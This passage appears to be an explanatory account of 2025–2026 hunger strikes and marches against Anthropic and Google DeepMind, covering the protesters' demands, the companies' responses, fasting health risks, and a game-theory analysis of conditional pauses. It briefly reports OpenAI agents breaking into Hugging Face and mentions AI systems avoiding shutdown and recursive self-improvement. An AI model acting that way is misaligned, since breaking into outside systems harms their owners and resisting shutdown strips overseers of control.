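A supporter made a more tactical version of this case online, arguing that many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a hunger striker at their entrance would cause more argument inside the company than at a firm where fewer do. The supporter added that Amodei had often spoken publicly about the dangers of AI and would look inconsistent if the company treated the striker badly. The supporter conceded that protesting outside the most reckless developer would make more sense at first glance, but thought OpenAI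 would have removed Reichstadter sooner. Reichstadter also had a practical reason to avoid OpenAI, because police had arrested him there in February.

### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic did not respond publicly. It did not immediately answer Business Insider's request for comment in the first week, and it had still not commented publicly when The San Francisco Standard wrote about the fast in the second week. Five months later, Morgan reported that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had responded.

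Anthropic has not explained its silence. A meeting would have taken Amodei an hour, but it might have encouraged other people to stop eating until he met them too. A public refusal would have brought more news coverage of the hunger strike. Saying nothing was probably the easiest course as long as Reichstadter stayed well enough to continue.

In June 2026 Anthropic took a position that overlapped with one of Reichstadter's demands. Fortune (2026) reports that the company urged an industry-wide pause in AI development in a blog post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. They wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Because the post presents the company's own rate of progress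 as the reason for concern and came more than eight months after the fast ended, it is weak evidence that Reichstadter changed anyone's mind. He had also asked Anthropic to stop on its own, but it went on releasing more capable models and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What a month without food does to the body

The body stores enough glucose for about a day. After that it relies mainly on fat, some of which the liver turns into ketones, an alternative fuel for the brain. According to Wilkins, Reichstadter was well into this phase by the ninth day. The brain still needs some glucose, and the body makes part of it by breaking down muscle. George Cahill, a physician who studied long fasts, estimated that people lose about 75 grams of protein a day at the start and about 20 grams a day after several weeks. People can survive for weeks because this loss slows, but it continues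 and affects the heart as well as the limbs.

As the weeks pass, blood pressure and heart rate fall, and the person feels weak, cold and dizzy on standing. A shortage of potassium or magnesium can disturb heart rhythm and cause sudden death. The body stores only a few weeks' supply of thiamine, or vitamin B1. Running out can cause Wernicke's encephalopathy, a brain disorder that brings confusion, loss of balance and abnormal eye movements, and can permanently damage memory.

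Reichstadter took vitamins and electrolytes, but these supply no energy or protein and do not make a fast of this length safe. In the 1981 hunger strike by Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland, ten men, mostly in their twenties, died after 46 to 73 days. Shorter fasts can also be dangerous, because illness, age or a low starting weight can cause serious complications much earlier.

Eating again after a fast is also dangerous, because it can cause refeeding syndrome. During the fast, the body's stores of phosphate, potassium and magnesium run down, although blood tests may look normal. When the person eats, carbohydrate triggers a surge of insulin, which moves these minerals from the blood into the cells. Their levels in the blood can then collapse within days. Without enough phosphate, cells can't make or use energy properly, and the heart and breathing muscles may fail. The body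 also starts to retain salt and water, which a weakened heart may be unable to handle, and processing the carbohydrate uses up the remaining thiamine.

In a 2008 review in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, Mehanna, Moledina and Travis trace the first descriptions of the syndrome to prisoners freed after the Second World War, some of whom had survived starvation and fell ill when they were fed. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidelines for doctors, considers anyone who has eaten little or nothing for more than ten days to be at high risk, and Reichstadter fasted for three times as long.

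Giving in to a hunger strike does not immediately end the danger to the striker. By the fourth week, the striker needs medical care whether or not the company has agreed to the demands, so a company that waits until the striker looks close to collapse may act too late.

Reichstadter ended his strike without getting a halt or a meeting. It is less clear why he stopped when he did. He had told The San Francisco Standard that he would be there "as long as I can", but the part of his closing statement that Morgan quotes is about politics rather than his health. In it he accused "corrupt and inept governments" of protecting a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race. After first appealing to the consciences of people inside one company, he was now blaming the governments that let it operate. Afterwards he worked independently to recruit what he called "a viable coalition of individuals who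 are willing to push back".

### A sympathy fast in India

Reichstadter's protest spread within days. The London strikers began theirs without coordinating with him beforehand, and in Bengaluru a 24-year-old engineering graduate, Samuel Shadrach, livestreamed a fast on YouTube. ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover* covered his thirteenth day, which was Reichstadter's twenty-third. Shadrach wanted binding treaties, especially between the United States and China, to halt the development of superintelligence. Besides extinction, he feared that a few AI chief executives could end up ruling the world.

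Shadrach would have preferred to fast outside an AI company's office, but said he needed $20,000 and help with a visa to do it. He committed to at least 18 days and said at the outset that he would not fast to death, so no company or government was under much pressure to respond. He said openly that he was seeking attention for the argument, but he got less than he wanted. ThePrint reports that the comments on his channel were more about his health than about AI, and one viewer told him the fast wasn't working and he should find another way.

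### Elliot Callender's fast in 2026

On 23 November 2026 another man, 22-year-old Elliot Callender, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He had demonstrated against both Anthropic and OpenAI in the months before. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that his main demand was that Anthropic "stop doing RSI", or recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic had given Callender a reason to focus on RSI. On 10 November, it said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Shares began trading on 19 November, and about a hundred people protested outside the offices that day, according to Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). Callender began his fast four days later.

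A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four days. On Thanksgiving, the fourth day, several others sat with him around a table set with empty plates. Articles published on 27 November describe him as on his third day, but by his own daily count it was the fifth.

Callender published eight conditions and said that he would stop if any one of them came about. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) gives the full set:

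| What would end the fast | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| A warning on every Anthropic product, headed "AI might kill everyone" | Anthropic |
| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral treaty | Anthropic |
| Ratification of a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training | Governments |
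| Use of executive powers to halt RSI within the United States | California or the federal government |
| A better use for his time, such as work on improving human cognition | Callender |
| A credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Researchers |
| A collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours | Nobody in particular |
| His health falls below limits he has set himself | Nobody in particular |

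Callender demanded a stricter halt than Reichstadter did. Reichstadter asked Anthropic to use its resources to stop the race but didn't say how much it should spend, and he accepted limited AI systems. Callender wanted the company to end all AI research and spend most of its money on lobbying. He probably didn't expect a business that had just sold shares to the public to agree.

Callender's request for a product warning was more realistic. The warning would explain why AI systems with very different goals might all benefit from gathering resources or avoiding being shut down (instrumental convergence). It would also state how long researchers had been discussing human extinction, and describe the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic might well have balked at describing a competitor's accident on its own products.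 But Callender was asking the company to be as frank with its users as it had been with investors. TechSpot points out that Anthropic had already warned investors in its prospectus that AI could kill everyone. American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks to their business.

Reichstadter had wanted something similar. He told Zhou that Anthropic was "not fulfilling its duty" to make society understand the risk, but he left it to the company to work out how. Callender specified a heading, the contents and where the text should appear, so that anyone who opened Claude could see whether the company had complied. The smallest concession that would end the fast also changed, from a private conversation with one man in 2025 to a public notice to Claude's users in 2026. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a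 Ukrainian news brief, puts the number of users at about 250 million.

The warning Callender demanded would not have slowed RSI, so if Anthropic had agreed to it, he would have ended his fast against self-improving AI while the work continued. He seems to have seen the warning as a way to alarm the public rather than as a solution, since he planned to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic accepted it. He was also asking Californians to call Governor Gavin Newsom's office and press for a special legislative session on RSI.

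Callender's conditions about his time and health make the fast safer for him, but they also reduce the pressure on Anthropic. If the company believes he will stop when his health falls below a set limit, it has less reason to fear that he will die outside its office. Callender tried to keep up the pressure by openly warning the company of bad publicity, whereas Reichstadter had talked mostly about what Amodei owed him. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, quotes Callender as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days". The shortest of the fatal fasts in Northern Ireland had lasted 46 days.

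InternetUA reports the opposite, that Callender wanted to avoid a longer fast to spare Anthropic bad publicity, but this looks like a misreading of the same remark. The brief is also the source for how staff reacted. In it, Callender says that he talked to several Anthropic employees, and to people he took to be from the venture capital firm a16z, and that they were sympathetic. Even if InternetUA reported this correctly, it is only his impression of conversations on the pavement, and people may have been kind to him because he hadn't eaten for days.

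Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked about the protest. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported on 2 December that Callender was on his tenth day without food and still outside the building.

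## The hunger strike outside Google DeepMind

PauseAI spent the summer of 2025 campaigning lawfully against Google DeepMind, before anyone fasted outside the company's London offices. It wanted Google to keep its promise to governments to be open about how it tested its most capable models, which was much less than the hunger strikers later asked for.

### The missing safety report

At a 2024 international summit in Seoul, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that no country enforces. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI focused on two of them. One is to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The other is to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in the testing.

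In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which PauseAI considered arguably the most capable model available at the time, without publishing anything about its safety tests. Details came out over the next five months, as PauseAI and TIME recount:

| Date (2025) | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Releases the model without a safety report |
| 3 April | Tells the news site TechCrunch that there is no report because the release is "experimental" |
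| 9 April | Tells Fortune that it tested the model before release, but doesn't answer questions about the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models |
| 16 April | Publishes a short safety report, known as a model card, that makes no mention of outside testers |
| 28 April | Adds detailed test results and mentions outside testers without naming them |
| 29 August | Tells TIME that the institute received the model only after its release, and names three other organisations that tested it |

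PauseAI concluded that Google had broken the spirit of the pledge on risk assessment and the letter of the pledge on outside testers. The charge about testers is more convincing. Google said it had run its own tests before release, and the risk-assessment pledge leaves companies some room to decide when outside evaluation is appropriate. But Google would not say whether a government had tested the model when reporters asked directly. Its best defence is that the pledge on outside testers, at least as PauseAI quotes it, sets no deadline.

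Calling the model "experimental" was a poor excuse, because days earlier Google had made it available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

### PauseAI's June protest

On Monday 30 June, PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's building on Handyside Street, in the King's Cross area of London. The group had predicted more than 100 attendees. Afterwards, in *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), it called the event its biggest protest yet but gave no count. According to Loubser, PauseAI's protest in the neighbourhood two years earlier had consisted of two men, Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller.

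PauseAI demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state, for each release, which government agencies and outside organisations tested the model and when. The group still openly called for a pause in frontier development, but Google could have met these three demands without giving up any research. It would also have been hard for Google to call them unreasonable, since it had signed the pledges.

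PauseAI argued that if companies can ignore their promises while models are still fairly harmless, they are unlikely to keep them when models are dangerous and competition is fiercer.

Some protesters were much blunter. Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, told Loubser that if anyone built an AI that people could not control, "everyone is going to die". Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia and lobbies the US Congress on AI, also warned of extinction, but he asked only that AI companies be regulated in the way a meat packer or a hairdresser already is.

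A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Loubser that the company was committed to developing AI "safely and securely" and would continue to adapt its testing and reporting as the technology changed. The spokesperson did not accept any of the three demands or mention the Seoul pledges.

### The letter from 60 parliamentarians

PauseAI volunteers emailed their members of parliament, and on 29 August the group's British branch published an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), with the same three demands. Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025) that 60 politicians had signed it, and PauseAI UK later listed 63. The signatories came from more than ten parties and sat at Westminster and in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner.

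The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They reminded Hassabis that he had said AGI might arrive within five years, but did not ask him to slow down. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, told TIME that releasing an experimental model to the public was like a carmaker asking drivers to report back when their brakes failed.

Other AI companies had also published safety reports late or not at all. Elon Musk's xAI had released its Grok 4 model in July without a safety report, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. Joseph Miller, by then the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had focused on Google because it was nearby.

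A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. This was true but misleading, because the institute received Gemini 2.5 only after the public did and so could not have caught a problem before release.

PauseAI learned who had tested one model, which was part of what it had asked for, but Google did not define deployment or give a timetable for future reports. TIME's questions probably helped, because a company that ignores a protest group may still want to answer a magazine that is about to publish accusations from 60 politicians. The hunger strikers asked Hassabis for a promise about the future and got a much vaguer answer.

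### Trazzi and Sheremet begin to fast

Michaël Trazzi began his fast outside Google DeepMind's offices in Pancras Square, also in King's Cross, a week after the letter. Business Insider reported that he had been there for three days by Sunday 7 September, so his first day was Friday 5 September.

Trazzi was 29 and came from Saint-Cloud, near Paris. He had studied computer science and AI because he wanted to work on AI safety, and then did research at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival and closed in 2024. He also worked as a software engineer before making a podcast, short videos and films about AI policy, including a documentary about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He used both his technical knowledge and his skill at making things people would watch during and after the fast.

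He did not think the AI models of 2025 could directly cause a catastrophe. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, a Business Insider essay based on a conversation with him, he said the real danger would come with recursive self-improvement, which might produce a system far better than any person at designing viruses or other weapons. He thought it more likely than not that developers would reach that stage before 2030.

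Trazzi's first stated reason for fasting was to support Reichstadter, whom he described as an ally. He said he probably wouldn't have been in Pancras Square without Reichstadter's example. He also saw a "mismatch" between how serious people said the danger was and how they behaved, and wanted his own actions to match his beliefs.

Remmelt (2025), in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, reposted Trazzi's opening statement on LessWrong and wondered whether such fasts might become a trend. By then or soon after, Denys Sheremet decided to join. He flew in from Amsterdam and, based on The San Francisco Standard's count, began his fast around 6 September.

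Sheremet, Trazzi and Reichstadter all wrote that "we are in an emergency" in statements later published together online. Sheremet pointed out that Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and asked how the public could be expected to respond properly if people who saw the danger did not act as if it were an emergency.

Unlike Reichstadter, Sheremet set a limit in advance. He said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

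### How long the London fasts lasted

Trazzi stopped on Thursday 11 September, his seventh day. The San Francisco Standard reports that he had a fainting episode and that two doctors advised him to stop, while other accounts say he nearly fainted twice. During the fast he wrote that he thought the strikes were still short enough to be relatively safe, and that medics at King's Cross were willing to help if something went wrong. Reichstadter, who was 16 years older, continued for another 19 days.

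Sheremet continued without him and was still fasting on Saturday 13 September, about a week after he began, when he spoke to Reichstadter by video call. It is unclear exactly when he stopped. If he kept to the three-week limit he had set, he finished by late September.

Some later reports wrongly say that Trazzi fasted for several weeks. His publicity for the strikes may have added to the confusion. When advertising a film about them in *Documentary Screening At Mox*, he wrote that the protest had lasted more than 30 days, but only Reichstadter's fast in San Francisco came close to that. In a funding appeal for the same film, *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, he dated the London strike to September 2024, a year too early.

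### What they asked Demis Hassabis to say

Trazzi and Sheremet used the same words to ask Hassabis to state publicly that Google DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so", but neither asked him for a meeting.

Reichstadter had asked Anthropic to stop immediately, whatever its competitors did. Trazzi and Sheremet wanted Hassabis to promise that DeepMind would stop if every major rival agreed to stop too. Trazzi told Business Insider that he was not asking one laboratory to stop alone. He thought that if enough company leaders made the same promise, they could coordinate a pause.

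The two requests also rested on different complaints. Reichstadter's was partly about harm Anthropic had already done, whereas Trazzi's was almost entirely about systems Google DeepMind had not yet built. But all three strikers' statements called on managers, directors and employees to do "everything in their power" to stop the race towards more powerful general AI. Taken literally, that could include a company stopping alone, or employees refusing to work on frontier models. Trazzi and Sheremet introduced the conditional promise with the words "more concretely", and it was the part Hassabis could most easily accept.

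Trazzi described the promise inconsistently. In his opening statement he asked for a halt to *developing* frontier models, but he told Business Insider that he wanted Hassabis to promise not to *release* any more of them. A company that stopped releasing models could still train better ones in private and use them to speed up its own research, which was what Trazzi feared most. A halt to development would have ruled that out, so his opening statement is the better guide to what he wanted.

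### Google DeepMind's response

Google DeepMind did not immediately respond when Business Insider asked about the fast. Later in September, its communications director gave The Verge a general statement about the benefits of AI and the company's attention to safety. The company would not say why Hassabis had not replied to the strikers.

The company did speak to the press, so Morgan was wrong to write that it had not responded. But Trazzi exaggerated when he claimed in his screening notice that the protest had "forced a public response", because an ordinary press statement did not answer his request. Hassabis did not publicly address the idea of a conditional pause until January 2026.

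A conditional promise would have had little effect on Google at first, because its rivals showed no sign of agreeing to stop. Hassabis might still have had reasons to avoid it. Reporters would have asked which companies counted as major, whether Chinese developers were among them, and how anyone would check that the others had stopped. Like Anthropic, the company may also have worried about encouraging more hunger strikes. Google DeepMind did not give any of these reasons, so they are guesses.

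### Conversations with employees

As far as published accounts show, Hassabis did not come out to meet the strikers, but Trazzi said some Google DeepMind employees stopped to talk. During the fast, Trazzi wrote that people on the street who worked at Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony had supported him. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (2026), a post announcing his film, he said Google DeepMind employees had also supported the protest internally.

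These accounts come from Trazzi, who did not name the employees. They may well have supported him, but an employee who wished him luck on the way into work did not necessarily want the company to stop building frontier models. Trazzi also had friends at Google DeepMind, as he mentioned when reporting on the film, so some of the sympathy may have come from people who already shared his worries before the strike.

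Trazzi did not report an open letter from staff or a resignation over the strikers' demand. Either would have been much stronger evidence that the fast had changed something inside the company.

### Press coverage

The strikers were more successful with the press. Business Insider published two articles in the first few days, including the essay in Trazzi's own words, and Trazzi said he gave three more interviews within 24 hours. He later listed The Verge, The Telegraph, Sky News and Le Monde among the outlets that had covered the protest.

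The Telegraph's headline called the strikers "Anti-AI Doom Prophets", but its reporter, Matthew Field, took their argument seriously. *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (Murrell, 2025) quotes a passage in which he contrasted AI leaders' warnings about extinction with the hundreds of billions of dollars they were investing in new models. The strikers made a similar argument. Field also reported that they thought earlier protests had not gone far enough.

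Murrell replied on a technology blog that experts were sceptical about extinction, and suggested that job losses, mass surveillance, deepfakes and cybercrime might be better reasons to protest. She did not mention the promise that Trazzi and Sheremet wanted from Hassabis. She is only one reader, but her post shows how the coverage could spread word of the fast and the fear behind it without passing on the strikers' request.

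### The documentary

After the fast, Trazzi and a small team spent three months making a 22-minute documentary about it. He released it online on 8 January 2026, the day it premiered at Mox, a San Francisco venue, where he and Reichstadter were due to take questions. He also offered it as a reply to Mikhail Samin, who had criticised the hunger strikes online as they were happening.

The film cost about $13,500 in contractors' fees, mostly for editing. A private donor and Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, covered about $4,500 of that. One commenter on the funding page wanted people in AI safety to feel supported in taking "significant risks", and saw the hunger strike as a step toward that.

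Trazzi later reported 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of viewing for the film, an average of less than two minutes per view, so most people saw only a small part of it. The total viewing time equals about 7,000 complete viewings, which is still a far larger audience than the three protesters could have talked to on the pavement.

Trazzi thought the film's main effect was Hassabis's statement, a couple of weeks after its release, that he would pause if everyone else did. Trazzi had received many comments from friends at Google DeepMind, so he assumed that staff there had watched the film. He thought this had either put pressure on Hassabis or led a journalist to ask him whether he would pause.

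The comments are reasonable evidence that some employees saw the film, but they don't show that Hassabis did, or that it influenced his answer. The timing fits Trazzi's explanation, but Trazzi had been making the same request in the international press since September, and a journalist could have got the idea there or thought of it independently. Trazzi offered no account from Hassabis or the journalist connecting the answer to the film.

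## The demand for a conditional pause and how lab leaders answered it

In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet wanted Demis Hassabis to promise to halt frontier development if every other major company stopped too. This conditional pause became the main demand of two marches through San Francisco in 2026. Trazzi's new campaign, Stop the AI Race, took the demand to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google.

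### What each company would have to promise

The organisers worded the promise in several ways. On the event page for the first march, Stop The AI Race (2026) wanted every chief executive to commit to pausing "if every other lab does the same". Taken literally, that would let any start-up block the pause by refusing to join. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) asked more carefully whether the companies would stop if every other major lab in the world "credibly" did so.

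Neither version lists the labs that count as major. The marchers went to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March, and to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in July, but not to Meta, which also builds large models. The phrase "in the world" includes Chinese developers, and Trazzi made this explicit in July by adding "(and China)" to the condition. If any major company kept going, all the others would be free from their promises. This protects a company from falling behind by keeping its promise, but it also makes a pause much less likely.

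The word "credibly" means a rival's press release would not be enough. The demand does not specify who would judge the evidence, how long the pause would last or what would end it. The pause would apply only to new models, so a company could keep selling its existing ones.

The promise also might never lead to a pause. Even if every major lab agreed to stop once the others did, none would have to stop first, so all of them could keep developing models indefinitely without breaking the promise.

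*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a similar pledge by lab employees, avoids this problem. Signatories agree to stop work on advancing AI for a set number of months once a set number of employees at every frontier lab have signed, so nobody has to go first. Trazzi may have had something similar in mind for the companies. Once everyone agreed to the conditional pause, he told Campbell (2026) in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI". The companies would still have to agree on a date.

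### A worked example

Whether such a promise changes anything depends on what the labs want. Suppose there are only two labs, A and B, and each must either race or stop. The scores in this table are illustrative. A prefers outcomes with higher scores, and B has the same preferences with the roles reversed.

| What the labs do | A's score if it most wants to race alone | A's score if it most wants both to stop |
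|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 4 |
| A races, B stops | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| A stops, B races | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the labs' situation. Lab A does better by racing whatever lab B does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if B stops, and 1 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped.

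A conditional promise changes little here. If B promises to stop when A does, A has no reason to believe it, because once A has stopped, B can raise its score from 3 to 4 by carrying on. A legally enforceable contract could solve this problem, but a chief executive's public statement is not one.

In the right-hand column, A's best choice is to match B. A prefers to stop if B stops (4 rather than 3) and to race if B races (1 rather than 0). Two labs with these preferences may race only because each expects the other to.

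If A thinks that B will stop with probability *p*, stopping is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Stopping is better when *p* is above one half. If A puts the chance at 20%, it races, because racing is worth 1.4 and stopping only 0.8. If B's promise raises A's estimate to 60%, stopping is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so A stops.

More labs make this harder. If there is a third lab, C, and a single lab racing is enough to ruin the halt for those that stopped, A needs a better-than-even chance that B and C will both stop. If A treats their decisions as independent, it has to be about 71% sure of each, because 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly one half. With four rivals, it has to be about 84% sure of each. This is one reason to ask every chief executive for the promise, and one reason the number of companies that count as "major" matters so much.

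It's hard to know which column describes the real companies. A chief executive who thinks the race could kill everyone should place little value on winning it, which suggests the right-hand column. Testimony to Canadian parliamentarians by the AI researcher David Krueger, who spoke at the marches, also supports that reading. He said the lab leaders were frightened of what they were building and wanted something to "defuse the race", but generally did not believe that was possible, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

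But a company can have the preferences in the middle column without being greedy or reckless. If its leaders think they are more careful than their rivals, they may sincerely believe that the safest outcome is for everyone else to stop while they continue. Several labs have justified their existence with a similar argument.

Verification could help even labs whose first choice is to race alone. In the middle column, suppose both labs have stopped but B secretly trains a model. B gets 4 if A does not find out, but only 1 if A does, because A then starts racing too. If the probability of detection is *d*, B gets 4 − 3*d* on average by cheating and 3 by being honest. B therefore gains by cheating only if its chance of getting caught is below one third.

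The threshold depends on how far a cheat could get before anyone noticed. With recursive self-improvement, a few months of secret work might produce a decisive lead, and late detection would be useless. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that frontier AI depends on massive computing infrastructure, which complicates monitoring. Inspectors can easily find a large data centre, but they would also have to tell whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

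### Whether the promise is empty

Many people object that a chief executive can safely make the promise, knowing that its condition will never be met. A general halt would need inspectors with a right of entry, penalties for cheating and China's participation, which only governments can arrange.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, lent this objection some support in September 2026 when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). China was not obviously preparing to stop either. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) describes the country as closing the gap, building a rival body to govern AI and betting on open-source models. Such models would make a pause harder to enforce, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep training it.

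The usual reply accepts that the promise is easy to make, and treats this as a reason to make it. A company that won't agree to stop even if every competitor stops can no longer blame competition for its pace. If all the companies make the promise, governments can negotiate a treaty knowing that their own industry has accepted the principle, and the companies will find it harder to lobby against one.

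This is a good argument for asking but a weaker one for relying on the answer, because a lab that secretly prefers to race alone would also make a promise it never expected to keep. Outsiders would learn more from steps that require the company to spend money or effort, such as funding research on verification or lobbying for a treaty.

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, and Lawfare has examined whether the labs could lawfully agree to a pause. The form of the demand has a practical advantage, because a chief executive who says only what their own company would do probably runs less legal risk than one who signs a pact with competitors.

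### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

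Hassabis then said he had long hoped that, as AGI came close, the best researchers would take the final steps together in an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

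Hassabis spoke of advocating a pause but did not promise that Google DeepMind would halt, which was less than the hunger strikers had asked for. He also seemed to be thinking of a "threshold moment" that he did not believe had arrived. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that, in the same week, Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI and gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade. Wright called his answer "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expected the other companies to agree any time soon.

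Hassabis had already refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause. One of his main reasons, he later said, was that only the signatories would have stopped, and nobody would have monitored them. A conditional pause meets that objection because it takes effect only if everyone credibly stops.

Hassabis's other reason would apply even if the whole world paused. Chips and data centres would keep improving, so when the pause ended, many more people could afford to build a powerful system. Hassabis thought this would replace a race between a few companies whose leaders knew each other with a far wilder one. He did not raise this problem again in his Davos answer. A pause could avoid it by also limiting AI chip production, or by lasting only as long as the final, collaborative stage he described, but Stop the AI Race asked for neither.

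The wording of Chang's question closely matched Trazzi's own request, which gives some support to his belief that the protest influenced the exchange. But the purposes she mentioned, giving regulation and society time to adjust, also resemble those of the 2023 letter. The protests may have helped prompt her question, but they are less likely to have been the source of Hassabis's answer, since he presented it as something he was already "on record" as wanting.

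Dario Amodei appeared with Hassabis at a session in Davos. According to the event page for the march held in March, Amodei said that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. The campaigners who published the page were trying to hold him to the remark, and they quoted only part of it. Even by their account, he was describing a situation in which OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Chinese developers were not competing.

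In an essay he published that month, Amodei wrote that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and that he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. In the terms of the worked example, he put the chance that everyone else would stop close to zero.

### Anthropic drops its own commitment to pause

Anthropic already had a commitment to pause that did not depend on what anyone else did, and gave it up a month after Davos. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

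Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other contains measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

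The marchers said that Anthropic had "quietly dropped" its commitment to pause. It had dropped the commitment, but they were only partly right that it did so quietly. The company announced the new policy on its website the same day and gave its reasons at length. However, the announcement (Anthropic, 2026) does not mention pausing, and the argument against pausing unilaterally appears only in the policy itself.

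In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic did not mention protests, which is unsurprising because the change moved the company away from what the protesters wanted.

Anthropic's old commitment was stricter than the conditional pause the marchers wanted. It required Anthropic to stop if its own models became too dangerous to handle, even if every rival continued, while a conditional pause would require it to stop only if its rivals stopped too. Anthropic dropped the old commitment on the grounds that stopping alone could backfire, which is not a reason to refuse a conditional pause.

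Anthropic's new policy contains similar promises, called "competitor-contingent commitments". Under these, the company aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The commitments concern safeguards and are not a promise to halt, but they show that Anthropic was willing to write a condition about its competitors into a formal policy.

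The change also damaged trust in promises by any lab. Shortly afterwards, thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all the labs' safety commitments worthless. That is a serious problem for the conditional pause, which works only by making each company more confident about the others. If a company known for caution drops a promise when it becomes hard to keep, its competitors have less reason to rely on its next one.

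### The march of 21 March

Trazzi presented the first march as a response to Anthropic's decision. On Saturday 21 March the protesters met at noon outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street, where Guido Reichstadter had fasted. They planned to walk to OpenAI in Mission Bay, then to xAI in the Mission District, and finish in Dolores Park, with speeches at each office.

The speakers and supporters included Krueger; Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI; and Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley. People from PauseAI, QuitGPT and Humans First also took part. Reichstadter marched too, although he had asked Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

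The march probably drew between 100 and 200 people. Trazzi expected about 140. Campbell reported "dozens" outside Anthropic, where the march started, and Futurism put the number at nearly 200. The event page lists 189 attendees, but that figure comes from online registrations. Trazzi called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

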